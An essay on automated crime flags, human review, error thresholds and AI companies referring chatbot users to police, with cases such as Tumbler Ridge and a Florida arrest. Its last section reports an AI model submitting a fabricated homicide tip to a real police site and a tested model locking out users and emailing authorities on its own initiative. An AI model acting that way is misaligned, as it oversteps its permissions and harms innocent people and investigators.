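# Human Review and Automated Action in Police Referrals and Fraud Enforcement

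## Flags, reviewers and the cost of each kind of error

Companies, banks and public agencies use software to look for crime among the people they deal with. A chatbot company scans conversations for threats of violence, a bank scans payments for signs of fraud, a benefits agency compares claims with employers' records, and a police force compares a face on a shop camera with its stored photographs. When the software finds a possible match, it produces a flag, which is an automated signal that a message, image, payment, account or person may be linked to wrongdoing.

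After a flag, the software sometimes blocks the payment or closes the account without a person approving the individual case, which is automated enforcement. Sometimes an employee reads the flag and makes a referral, passing information about the suspected person to the police or to a body that serves the police. Some flags lead to an arrest or a finding of fraud, and some of the people affected did nothing wrong. Most of the argument about these systems is over when a person should have to decide before any action is taken, and when software may act alone, at scale, and leave people to correct its mistakes.

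Many flags come from hash matching or classifiers. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known ones, so it finds only files that somebody has already catalogued. A classifier is a model that estimates whether new content or behaviour belongs to a category such as fraud. It usually gives a score, and its operator chooses the cut-off that triggers a flag. Raising the cut-off reduces false positives (flags or sanctions against someone who did nothing wrong) but increases false negatives (wrongdoing that nobody flagged or acted on), and no setting eliminates both.

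### From a warning to a conviction

How much a false positive matters depends on how far along the road to punishment it travels.

| Step | Who can undo it | What a mistake costs an innocent person |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The user, by ignoring it | A moment's attention, perhaps some embarrassment |
| Payment hold | The bank, in hours or days | A late rent payment or a lost purchase |
| Account closure | The company, on appeal | No access to money, customers, messages or photographs, sometimes for good |
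| Referral | Nobody completely, since the police keep what they have read | A police file, possibly a visit or a search |
| Arrest | The police can release the person but cannot take the arrest back | Time in a cell, lost work, a record |
| Charge | A prosecutor or a judge can drop it | Legal fees, detention before trial, pressure to plead guilty |
| Conviction | An appeal court, often years later | Prison, and a criminal record afterwards |

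Cases can skip steps. A bank may hold a payment without telling the police, and a company may refer a user to the police but leave the account open. A benefits agency can find someone guilty of fraud and demand money back without an arrest.

The sharpest change in the table comes at referral, because the organisation that made the mistake can no longer reverse it. The decision now belongs to somebody else, who may know little about how the flag arose. An arrest itself does damage. American police arrest more than 10 million people a year, and Brookings' *The economic costs of pretrial detention*, which summarises work by the economists Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, reports that people lose jobs, housing and contact with their families even when the detention is brief and no conviction follows.

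One mistake also makes the next more likely. Dobbie, Yang and Jacob Goldin examined more than 420,000 criminal defendants in Philadelphia and Miami and found that detention before trial raised the chance of conviction, mostly through plea deals, according to the American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018). Later stages therefore can't be relied on to catch earlier errors. The 147 people exonerated in the United States in 2024 had lost an average of 13.5 years each, according to the National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025). In 51 of those cases, no crime had occurred.

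### In the loop, on the loop and on appeal

A human in the loop must approve each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the software acts and a person supervises, samples or reverses what it does. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first arrangement to a gate and the second to a switch. Suppose a bank's software proposes a hold on a payment. The analyst is a gate if the hold needs their approval, and a switch if it goes ahead unless they cancel it within ten minutes. The two screens may look nearly identical, but if the analyst is away, the hold takes effect only in the second case.

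Human review and automated action differ in whether a person can stop a decision before it takes effect, regardless of how fast the system works. Software that holds its decisions all day and releases them only after an evening review gives the reviewer a chance to stop each one. A monthly audit can change how the system treats the next customer, but it comes too late for the customer whose account the software closed three weeks ago. An appeal reopens the individual case, but only after the person has felt the consequence, and only if that person knows about the decision and has the means to contest it. People rarely appeal against a referral because they seldom hear of it.

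A compulsory sign-off does not guarantee careful review. On Baum and Laux's definition it puts a human in the loop however routine it has become, because their categories describe who causes what and leave open whether anyone is thinking. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) goes further, saying that a sign-off given as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each case as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping as the caseload grows, while supervision from outside depends on a vigilance that fades. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The same work recounts research from 1999 in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves.

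For these reasons, knowing that "there is a human in the loop" tells us very little about a system. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) coined the title of *Humanwashing*, modelled on "greenwashing", for language that uses the phrase to suggest safety without examining what the person does. Meaningful human review is a more demanding standard, which requires a reviewer with the evidence, time, competence and authority to reach a different result.

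### Why flags for rare crimes are mostly wrong

Even an attentive reviewer starts with the cases the software flags. The share of those cases that actually involve wrongdoing, called precision, depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases examined that involve wrongdoing.

A hypothetical company has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom are planning violence. Its classifier catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. A hypothetical bank has a million new accounts, 2% of which belong to scammers. Its classifier catches 90% of the scam accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

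| | Planned violence | Scam accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Real wrongdoers | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| True flags | 990 | 18,000 |
| False flags | about 100,000 | 980 |
| Precision | about 1% | about 95% |

The company's classifier is, if anything, the better of the two, yet about 99 of every 100 people it flags are innocent. Its false positive rate is only a tenth of one percent, but it is applied to 100 million people, so it wrongly flags about 100,000 of them.

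The odds of guilt after a flag equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the classifier's likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which it flags the guilty divided by the rate at which it flags the innocent. The company's ratio is 990, so a flag raises the odds of guilt from 1:99,999 to about 1:101. The bank's ratio is 900, but the odds beforehand are 1:49, so a flag raises them to about 18:1. Reading a tiny rate of false flags as a high probability of guilt is an old mistake that lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general condition: when the base rate is far below the rate of false flags, most flagged people are innocent.

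Real instruments are much worse than these invented ones at separating high-risk from low-risk people. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, studied the scores that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offence before trial. At a base rate of 3%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for its "high risk" label to be right half the time. Current tools reach about 2 to 6, which gives a precision of roughly 6% to 16%. Rescaling the scores to make the stated probabilities accurate does not help, because the same people stay above and below the cutoff.

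Pollanen also proves a result about fairness for a simplified model in which a tool counts entries on a person's record. If police watch one group more closely, its innocent members collect more entries, so more of them cross the threshold. Precision is then lower for that group even if its members offend at the same rate as everyone else.

All of this assumes a known base rate. The invented company has 1,000 dangerous users by assumption, but a real company would have to guess the number. It could estimate its precision by following up a sample of flags, but it wouldn't discover its false negatives, the dangerous users it failed to flag, until one of them acted.

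### What a reviewer adds

The usual safeguard against false flags is to have a person check them. When the EU's Court of Justice allowed software to screen airline passengers' records, it relied partly on human reviewers to control false positives, according to *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025). How much a reviewer can make up for a weak flag also depends on arithmetic.

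Suppose a reviewer at the invented company reads all 101,000 or so flags and passes on 95% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. About 940 real planners go forward, along with 2,000 innocent people. Precision rises from 1% to about 32%, a large improvement, but two thirds of the people reported are still innocent. If the reviewer instead passes on 10% of the false flags, 10,000 innocent people go forward and precision reaches only about 9%. Pollanen suggests dividing 1 by the precision to see how many people the police must detain to stop one offender. By that measure, the police would detain about three people for each real planner at the 2% rate and nearly twelve at the 10% rate.

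The second reviewer clears 90% of innocent people, which is hardly negligent. But at five minutes each, the files take about 8,400 hours to review, and only about one in a hundred is a true case. The reviewer also tends to see the same message that misled the classifier. A joke that the software mistakes for a threat may well look like one to a tired employee who knows nothing else about the person who wrote it. Review helps most when it adds new information, such as from a phone call or a look at the rest of the account.

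### The threshold for acting

Whether 32% is good enough depends on what is about to happen to the person. Let p be the probability of wrongdoing, given everything known about the case. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Acting carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the person may be innocent. Doing nothing carries an expected cost of p × C_FN, because the person may be guilty. Acting is better when

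p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

and solving for p gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so the units are arbitrary. Legal theorists derive standards of proof in the same way. *Legal Probabilism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a threshold of 90% if a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal, and 50% if the two are equally bad. Computer scientists treat setting a classifier's cut-off as the same kind of problem, and Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* is a standard reference. The simple version ignores the benefits of correct decisions, and including them changes the numbers but not the method.

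Suppose that letting a fraud through is 20 times as bad as briefly holding an honest customer's payment. The threshold for a hold is then 1/21, or about 5%, so a bank following the rule would hold payments near the threshold even though nineteen in twenty of them were honest. For an arrest, suppose that a wrongful one is 10 times as bad as a missed one. The threshold is then 10/11, or about 91%. Only 1% of the invented company's flags are correct, which is below both thresholds. After the careful review, the share is several times the threshold for a hold but still far below the threshold for an arrest. To reach 91%, the reviewer would have to let through fewer than one in a thousand of the false flags.

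Someone who favours wide reporting to the police will object that a cost of 1 for a missed case is too low. If the case is a massacre and the false positive is an awkward visit from two officers, the missed case might be 200 times as costly. The threshold then falls to about 0.5%, and the company should report all 101,000 people. This is a serious objection, and no formula can determine what a life is worth against a frightened household. But C_FN should count only the harm that acting would have prevented. A police force that receives 101,000 reports cannot investigate them properly, so each report prevents less harm than it would alone. Precision is also an average. Some flags have a much higher p than others, and a company can report those and take milder action on the rest.

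American law sets the threshold for an arrest well below 91%. For *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, translated legal phrases into percentages. Their answers averaged 50% for probable cause, the standard for an arrest, and 90% for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under the formula, those averages imply that a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and that a wrongful arrest is no worse than a missed one. One argument for the lower threshold is that an arrest opens an inquiry that later stages can correct, but the findings on detention and plea deals weaken that argument.

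The averages also hide a wide spread. In an earlier survey, which Kerr cites in his work on probable cause, 166 federal judges gave figures from 10% to 90%. Kerr complains that police warrant applications list the reasons for suspicion but leave out the checks that turned up nothing and the checks nobody made, which makes it hard for a judge to estimate p at all. Some judges would rather not put numbers on these standards. When the District of Columbia's appeal court reversed a robbery finding because the only witness had put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten, the dissenting judge called the effort to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold".

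### When review pays

Medicine has a close parallel. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) used two thresholds for the probability of disease to determine when a doctor should order a test before treating a patient. Below the lower threshold the doctor does nothing, and above the upper one the doctor treats at once. The test is worth ordering only between the two, where its result could change the decision.

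Human review is a test in this sense. It pays when

(false positives removed × C_FP) > (true cases lost × C_FN) + harm from delay + reviewers' cost.

If the invented company's flags led straight to arrests, the careful reviewer would spare about 98,000 innocent people and miss about 50 real planners. At 10 units of harm per wrongful arrest and 1 per missed planner, review would prevent 980,000 units of harm and add 50, so only a very expensive reviewer would cancel the benefit. The bank's scam flags each trigger a short hold, with 1 unit of harm per wrongful hold and 20 per missed scammer. There, the same reviewer would spare 960 honest customers, preventing 960 units of harm, but let through 900 scammers, adding 18,000. Review would make things worse even before counting the reviewer's pay. If the bank closed accounts instead, review would start to help once a wrongful closure did about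 as much harm as a scammer left in business.

The same numbers give Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds. Ignoring delay and wages, review beats doing nothing only if the reviewer's "yes" would raise p above the threshold for acting, and it beats acting at once only if the reviewer's "no" would bring p below it. For the payment hold, review is therefore worthwhile when p is between about 0.1% and 50%, and above 50% the software may as well act alone. For the arrest, the range is about 17% to 99.5%, which covers nearly every case in which anyone would consider an arrest. The company's 1% flags fall below this range because a reviewer's approval would still leave p too low to justify an arrest, so they need new evidence rather than a second opinion on the existing evidence.

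Delay narrows both ranges, and it can eliminate the first when a payment leaves the bank in seconds. A hold avoids this problem by stopping the money while someone reviews the payment.

### Blackstone's ratio

The weight of 10 for a wrongful arrest comes from a saying about trials by the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Lawyers often turn this into a rule that jurors should convict only if they are at least 91% sure.

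Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio converts to a 91% threshold only if it means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) showed that a 91% threshold can produce any ratio of actual mistakes, depending on how accurate juries are and how many defendants are guilty. If 1,000 defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty on the evidence, the rule convicts them all, including about 50 who are innocent. If each is 90% likely to be guilty, the rule acquits them all, including about 900 who are guilty. Setting software to a 91% threshold therefore doesn't determine how many innocent people an organisation will harm for each guilty one it misses.

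Not everyone accepts Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio. Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, argues that the principle took hold when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and that its effects on the system as a whole may now cancel its benefits, even for innocent defendants. Johnson, in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, treats the exact number as unimportant. On that reading, Blackstone's line expresses a general preference for false acquittals over false convictions. Much of the public does not share that preference. *Error Aversions and Due Process* reports surveys of more than 12,000 people in which most Americans rated the two errors as equally bad, which would put the threshold for conviction at a 50% probability of guilt.

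### Rights and group statistics

A deeper objection is that innocence gives a person a right, and a right is not just another harm to weigh against benefits. Dworkin (1985), in *A Matter of Principle*, imagines a "cost-efficient society" that never knowingly convicts an innocent person but chooses its trial procedures by weighing the suffering of those it convicts by mistake against the money saved. He finds this incoherent. Besides the "bare harm" of prison, an innocent prisoner suffers a "moral harm", the injustice itself, which exists even if nobody ever discovers it. Weighing suffering against savings leaves out this moral harm. An old, sick man hanged for a treason he did not commit may suffer little bare harm but enormous moral harm.

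Dworkin accepts imperfect procedures. Juries of twenty-five might make fewer mistakes than juries of twelve, but he thinks a society may decline to pay for them. In his view, people have a right to procedures that give the risk of injustice its proper weight, and the same weight for them as for everyone else. The threshold formula can meet this requirement if C_FP includes the injustice as well as the inconvenience, and if nobody lowers it for one group of people for the sake of savings.

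His argument assumes that a community sets the level of risk openly and in advance, and that its members face roughly equal chances of a false accusation. He allows for some inequality, so long as particular people do not bear a much greater risk. Automated flags fit poorly with both assumptions. Pollanen's closely policed group does not face an equal chance, and a company that picks its cut-off in private has made no public commitment that its users could accept or reject.

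Statistics alone may also not be enough to justify convicting someone. In a well-known puzzle described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nobody can tell which one stood aside. Any prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people would refuse to convict him on that basis. Philosophers disagree about why, and a few think the refusal is a prejudice, given how often eyewitnesses are wrong. American appeal courts have upheld convictions that rested solely on a DNA match from a database search. A flag can easily put someone in the same position as the prisoner. If 99 of the 100 accounts opened through one agent last week belonged to scammers, each customer looks 99% likely to be guilty, including the innocent one, because of what the others did. A bank could reasonably freeze any of these accounts for a day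 while it phones the customer, but a court would want evidence of what that customer did before convicting them.

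## AI companies that report chatbot users to the police

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, are real companies similar to the invented one that scanned its users for planned violence. Their software flags conversations, employees read the flagged ones, and the companies refer a few of the users to the police. Critics of automated policing usually ask for this kind of human review before a referral. Some of the referrals look justified and others are hard to judge. In one case the reviewers decided not to report a user who later killed eight people.

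### How a conversation reaches the police

OpenAI's process has four stages, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated tools, including classifiers, hash matching, blocklists and reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps), look for signs of trouble in what users write and how they behave. Trained employees then read each flagged conversation, along with the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user (who can appeal) or escalate the case. Staff investigate a small number of cases further, assessing the risk with structured criteria that OpenAI does not list. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and mental health and behavioural experts help it with difficult cases.

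A reviewer can decide whether to ban a user by comparing what the user wrote with the company's rules. To decide on a police referral, the reviewer has to predict what the user will do, and much of the evidence for that lies outside the conversation, such as whether the user owns a gun, has hurt anyone before, or has told a friend about a plan. OpenAI's reviewers can't visit the user or search a firearms register. The police can, which is a fair argument for referring people on much weaker evidence than an arrest would need. But a police visit is itself harmful to an innocent user, and the company can't control what the police do next.

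Anthropic's process looks similar from the outside. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Florida investigators wrote in an arrest report that the company's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and that a human review team had made the referral in their case. Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, lets it share personal data with the police where it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. The policy's wording is looser than OpenAI's test, since the harm need not be imminent and serious harm to property is enough. But a privacy policy only limits what a company may do, and the reviewers may well apply a stricter standard. *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Anthropic's position covers limited emergencies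 where disclosure is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Van Dort, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. The newspaper's headline described employees raising alarms about the user. After internal discussion, OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent threat.

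In February 2026 the same person, then aged 18, carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killing eight people and injuring 27. OpenAI contacted the police about the account only after the shooting. Once the attacker's name was public, the company found a second account the attacker had used, which its system for catching banned users who return had missed.

Canadian ministers met OpenAI later that month, and one of them complained afterwards that the company had offered no substantial new safety measures. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, committing the company to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated tools. OpenAI had also made its referral criteria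 more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a conversation. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. Her letter did not include an apology, which OpenAI made separately.

This false negative passed through human review. The software flagged the account, and a dozen people read the posts, far more than most flags get. It is less clear whether the review met every condition of meaningful human review. The readers could see the posts, and nobody has suggested that they had only minutes to decide. But if the employees who raised alarms did not make the decision, the most worried people lacked the authority to act.

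The larger problem seems to have been the test for imminent planning. A user who never names a target or a date will not meet it, no matter how many people read the posts. Extra reviewers help only to the extent that they can disagree with each other and with the test. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of missing a dangerous user. If twelve reviewers judge independently and any one can trigger a referral, they all miss the user about once in 4,000 cases. If all twelve apply the same test and the test causes the miss, the chance stays at 50%.

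The dates in O'Leary's letter suggest that OpenAI missed another chance. She wrote that the company had brought in experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", so that work began before the shooting. The June account was already closed by then, and she mentions no effort to reread old cases under the new criteria. A company that loosens its criteria could apply the new ones to accounts it has already banned for violence. This would probably take little work, since those accounts are a tiny fraction of the total and someone has already read them.

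Hindsight makes it easy to judge the reviewers unfairly. The attack came about eight months after the ban, and if the police had received a report, they might have visited and found nothing they could act on. Other users presumably wrote similar things that June and hurt nobody. Without knowing how many, an outsider can't tell whether the old threshold was unreasonable or whether a reasonable threshold had a terrible result. That number is also needed to judge the new criteria. They would catch the Tumbler Ridge account, but a rule of reporting everybody who mentions a gun would catch it too, along with many harmless people.

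### Referrals that ended in police action

OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots, and in a post on 30 October 2026 it linked to two news stories as support. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) recounts one of them, which concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. The authorities accused him of telling ChatGPT, in conversations over two months, that he planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. He denies guilt through his lawyer.

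The lawyer's main complaint is that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If this is right, it's a serious gap. A sentence about killing someone reads very differently if the chatbot has just asked how the next chapter of a story should begin, and investigators can't know that without seeing the question. The information also passed through two governments before it reached the officers who detained him, and those officers had probably never spoken to anyone who had read the original exchange. None of this shows that he is innocent, and if the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But 54 days in custody is a heavy burden to impose on someone before anyone has settled whether the accusation is true.

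The other story, from the Florida television station WPBF, is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach. A Florida analyst has pleaded guilty after an OpenAI referral, which is the strongest confirmation in any of the known cases. But research on detention in Philadelphia and Miami suggests that even a guilty plea is weaker evidence when the defendant is in jail awaiting trial.

Two of Anthropic's referrals are also public. In August 2026 it referred a man who said he had been joking. In September it referred a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office and the next day that she had a new gun. Software flagged the statements, and human reviewers judged the threat credible and reported it. Deputies detained her at home without incident, and she told them she uses AI like a "diary". Court records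 list a felony charge on 30 September, and the court set her arraignment for 2 November.

Explanations such as "I was joking" or "it was my diary" are weak evidence of a false positive, because someone who had been planning an attack would have every reason to say the same thing. Innocent and guilty people are about equally likely to offer them, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the odds should hardly change. The message about the gun is more informative, because most people who vent about the police do not go on to say they have bought a gun. A reviewer who saw both messages had a reasonable case for telling someone, even if the woman is telling the truth about her diary.

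Whether an arrest was the right response is a separate question. The Florida law under which prosecutors charged her makes it a second-degree felony to send or post a written threat to kill or injure someone or to carry out a mass shooting, if another person may view it. A conviction would therefore show that she made a threat, but not that she meant to carry it out. The viewing condition is also awkward to apply, because she was writing to a chatbot, and the only people known to have read the messages before the police did were Anthropic's reviewers, who saw them because software had flagged them. A court may decide that this is enough, since the company's policies say that it can share data with the police. But a law against threatening people is an odd fit for a threat that its supposed target would never have seen without the referral.

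### Two hundred referrals without an error rate

The few public cases are the ones journalists noticed. In the same October post, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company serves hundreds of millions of people. If 500 million used ChatGPT in those months, it referred about one in every 2.5 million. That means either the automated tools have a very high cut-off or the reviewers dismiss nearly everything the tools flag.

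Neither the total nor the two news stories show how often OpenAI is right. Rijo notes that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users and conversations it had drawn them from. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that there is no figure for bans and none for an earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much the criteria O'Leary described have increased reporting. The Brazilian case isn't part of the total, since counting back 54 days from 13 August puts the farmer's detention in the third week of June, before the quarter began.

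| What an error rate would need | What it would show | Public for July to September 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Users or conversations scanned | How rare a referral is | No |
| Flags raised, and how many the reviewers dismissed | How much human review changes | No |
| Referrals made | The number of people at risk of a wrongful report | Yes, "over 200" |
| What the police found in each case | Precision | No |
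| Attacks by users whom OpenAI flagged but did not refer | Some of the false negatives | No |

The missing police findings matter most. If officers found a real plan behind 100 of 200 referrals, precision would be 50%. If they found one behind only ten, it would be 5%. Either figure might justify talking to the user at their front door, but both are far below the 91% threshold for an arrest. OpenAI decides whom to refer, but the police decide whether to talk to the person or arrest them. To choose sensibly they need to know the precision, which at present they would have to guess.

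Even good records would leave some cases undecided. Suppose officers visit a man who has written about attacking his workplace, and he never does. The visit may have stopped him, or he might never have attacked anyway, so a successful referral can look exactly like a false positive. Evidence of weapons, written plans or purchases would settle some of these cases, and researchers could compare people just above and just below the referral threshold. Both methods need the company and the police to share what they know about each case.

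OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI plans to include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it has not committed to publishing outcomes or error rates. It is also adding milder measures that need no reviewer. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such endings. These measures suit automation far better than police referrals do, because a novelist whose chat was ended by mistake would lose at most an afternoon's work.

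### What the law permits

American law leaves AI companies to decide whether to report users to the police. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids electronic communications providers from giving the government the contents of their customers' messages. One exception, 18 U.S.C. § 2702(b)(8), lets a provider disclose messages without a warrant if it believes in good faith that somebody could die or be badly hurt, and that the emergency calls for disclosure "without delay". The Act does not require disclosure even then. Van Dort concludes that OpenAI would have broken no American law by staying silent about the Tumbler Ridge account, and that it broke no Canadian law either, because Canada's privacy statute also permits emergency disclosure without requiring it.

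The words "without delay" help to explain why OpenAI's reviewers were looking for imminent planning, since it is hard to call a case an emergency when a worrying user has no apparent date or target. But the exception depends on what the provider honestly believes, which allows the looser criteria that OpenAI has since adopted. A company that would rather not get involved has about as much freedom not to report, so two firms could read the same conversation, reach opposite decisions and both comply with the law.

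Canada may tighten its rules in this area through Bill C-34, which would enact a Digital Safety Act and establish a Digital Safety Commission of Canada. In October 2026 the justice minister tabled a statement on how the bill affects rights under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, including freedom of expression, liberty, equality and protection against unreasonable search (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026).

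Section 8 of the Charter, which protects against unreasonable search, bears most directly on compulsory reporting. When a statute forces a company to hand over a conversation, the state is taking private messages, whereas a company that reports voluntarily is making its own choice. Under section 8, a law that authorises a search may intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary. Section 2(b), which protects freedom of expression, covers nearly any attempt to convey meaning except violence and threats of violence. A duty to report only real threats would therefore be fairly easy to defend. It would become harder to defend as its wording widened to include stories, jokes and angry diary entries, which make up most of what a classifier for violent language finds.

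### Arguments over a duty to report

Van Dort wants legislatures to make reporting compulsory. She argues that the present rules leave the public dependent on the whims of companies, which must make hard decisions without guidance. Her model is the American law on child abuse images, which requires providers to report what they find to a central clearing house. Companies would send conversations flagged as serious threats of violence to a tipline, and an independent body of experts would decide which to pass to the police. She points out that the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to inform the authorities promptly about serious threats to life or safety, which means that many of the same companies would need only modest changes.

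Giving the decision to an expert panel instead of the company has advantages. OpenAI has commercial reasons to avoid a reputation for informing on its customers, but since the Tumbler Ridge shooting it has also had legal reasons to report more of them. British Columbia is suing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that the company could have prevented the shooting, and Florida has sued over harms that include a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, as TechSpot reports. An expert panel would have neither motive. It could also review threats made on several companies' chatbots and notice a user who spreads a plan across them or moves to a new one after a ban.

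Even if the hypothetical company sent all its flags straight to a tipline, nearly all of them would still concern innocent people, because the crimes are rare. Experts at the tipline would then hold those people's private conversations on behalf of the state. The obvious remedy is for companies to filter the flags first, but then they would have to make the hard decisions themselves.

Penalties could make the filtering worse. A company that pays a fine for each threat it fails to report, but nothing for each innocent person it reports, has a strong incentive to report almost everyone. In the threshold formula, its private cost is large for a false negative and close to zero for a false positive, so its threshold for acting is also close to zero. A duty that applies only to threats the company knows about also gives it a reason to scan less, because it then has less to report. The child abuse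 law creates the same incentive because it does not require companies to search. A legislature could require companies to scan, but the state would then be ordering the surveillance of everyone's conversations.

Van Dort acknowledges the privacy problem, including OpenAI's concern about police turning up at the homes of people who have broken no law. An unexpected visit can frighten someone into a reaction that gets them hurt, especially if they are already in a mental health crisis. She thinks expert screening would reduce this risk but not remove it. She also concedes that her law might not have settled the Tumbler Ridge case, which prompted the proposal, because the threat there was not clearly imminent. That is a large concession, since a duty to report clear threats mostly covers cases that the companies already say they refer.

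Wide publicity about police reporting could also drive away both the people that reporting would help and the people it is meant to catch. People tell chatbots things that they would not tell a doctor or a friend, partly because they believe nobody is listening. A chatbot might calm someone frightened by their own violent thoughts or direct them to a crisis line, as OpenAI says ChatGPT tries to do. If that person learns that the conversation could be reported to the police, they may say nothing, and then nobody can calm them down or flag them. Someone planning an attack can switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company reads the conversations. The Lee County sheriff publicized reporting in this way after the September arrest by warning that users are "never truly anonymous."

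Psychotherapy offers some evidence on whether reporting threats reduces violence. Since a California court decided the Tarasoff case in the 1970s, many American states have required therapists to warn or protect people whom their patients threaten. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared states with and without such laws and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients confided less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is one study of a rare outcome, and a chatbot isn't a therapist, but the finding gives reason to doubt that more reporting necessarily reduces violence.

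The case for requiring AI companies to publish figures on their referrals is currently stronger than the case for requiring them to report users. Parliaments could require companies to publish how many flags and referrals they make, and require the police to record what each referral led to. These figures would not expose anyone's conversations, and they are needed to set a reporting threshold. Parliaments could also require companies to send the police the whole conversation when they refer someone, including the chatbot's replies, which would answer the Brazilian lawyer's complaint.

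### Software that contacts the police itself

In all these cases, a person decided to contact the police. On 18 July 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did so without a person making that decision. The model submitted a false tip about a homicide through the form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings.

Anthropic disclosed the episode in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), under the heading of submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the account at length. In an automated test, the model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did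 not prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields empty.

The tip seems to have done no harm. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it marked as spam in their records and that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. A slightly more convincing tip, with a description of a real passer-by and a working email address, might not have looked like spam. Anthropic did not discover what had happened until 28 September, 72 days after the submission. The police, who called the delay "unacceptable", say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October. A human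 on the loop is supposed to notice a mistake in time to reverse it, but a false lead in a murder inquiry could have done damage well within ten weeks.

Anthropic says the model seems to have been producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone. The tip is therefore quite different from behaviour the company described in May 2025. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which covers the safety tests of Claude Opus 4, researchers put the model in invented scenarios where its users were committing serious wrongdoing. They gave it access to a computer's command line and told it to take initiative. It often took bold action, including locking users out of systems and emailing evidence to the press and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that such intervention could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. The model was like a reviewer who sees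 only the documents provided and can't easily ask anyone else whether they are genuine.

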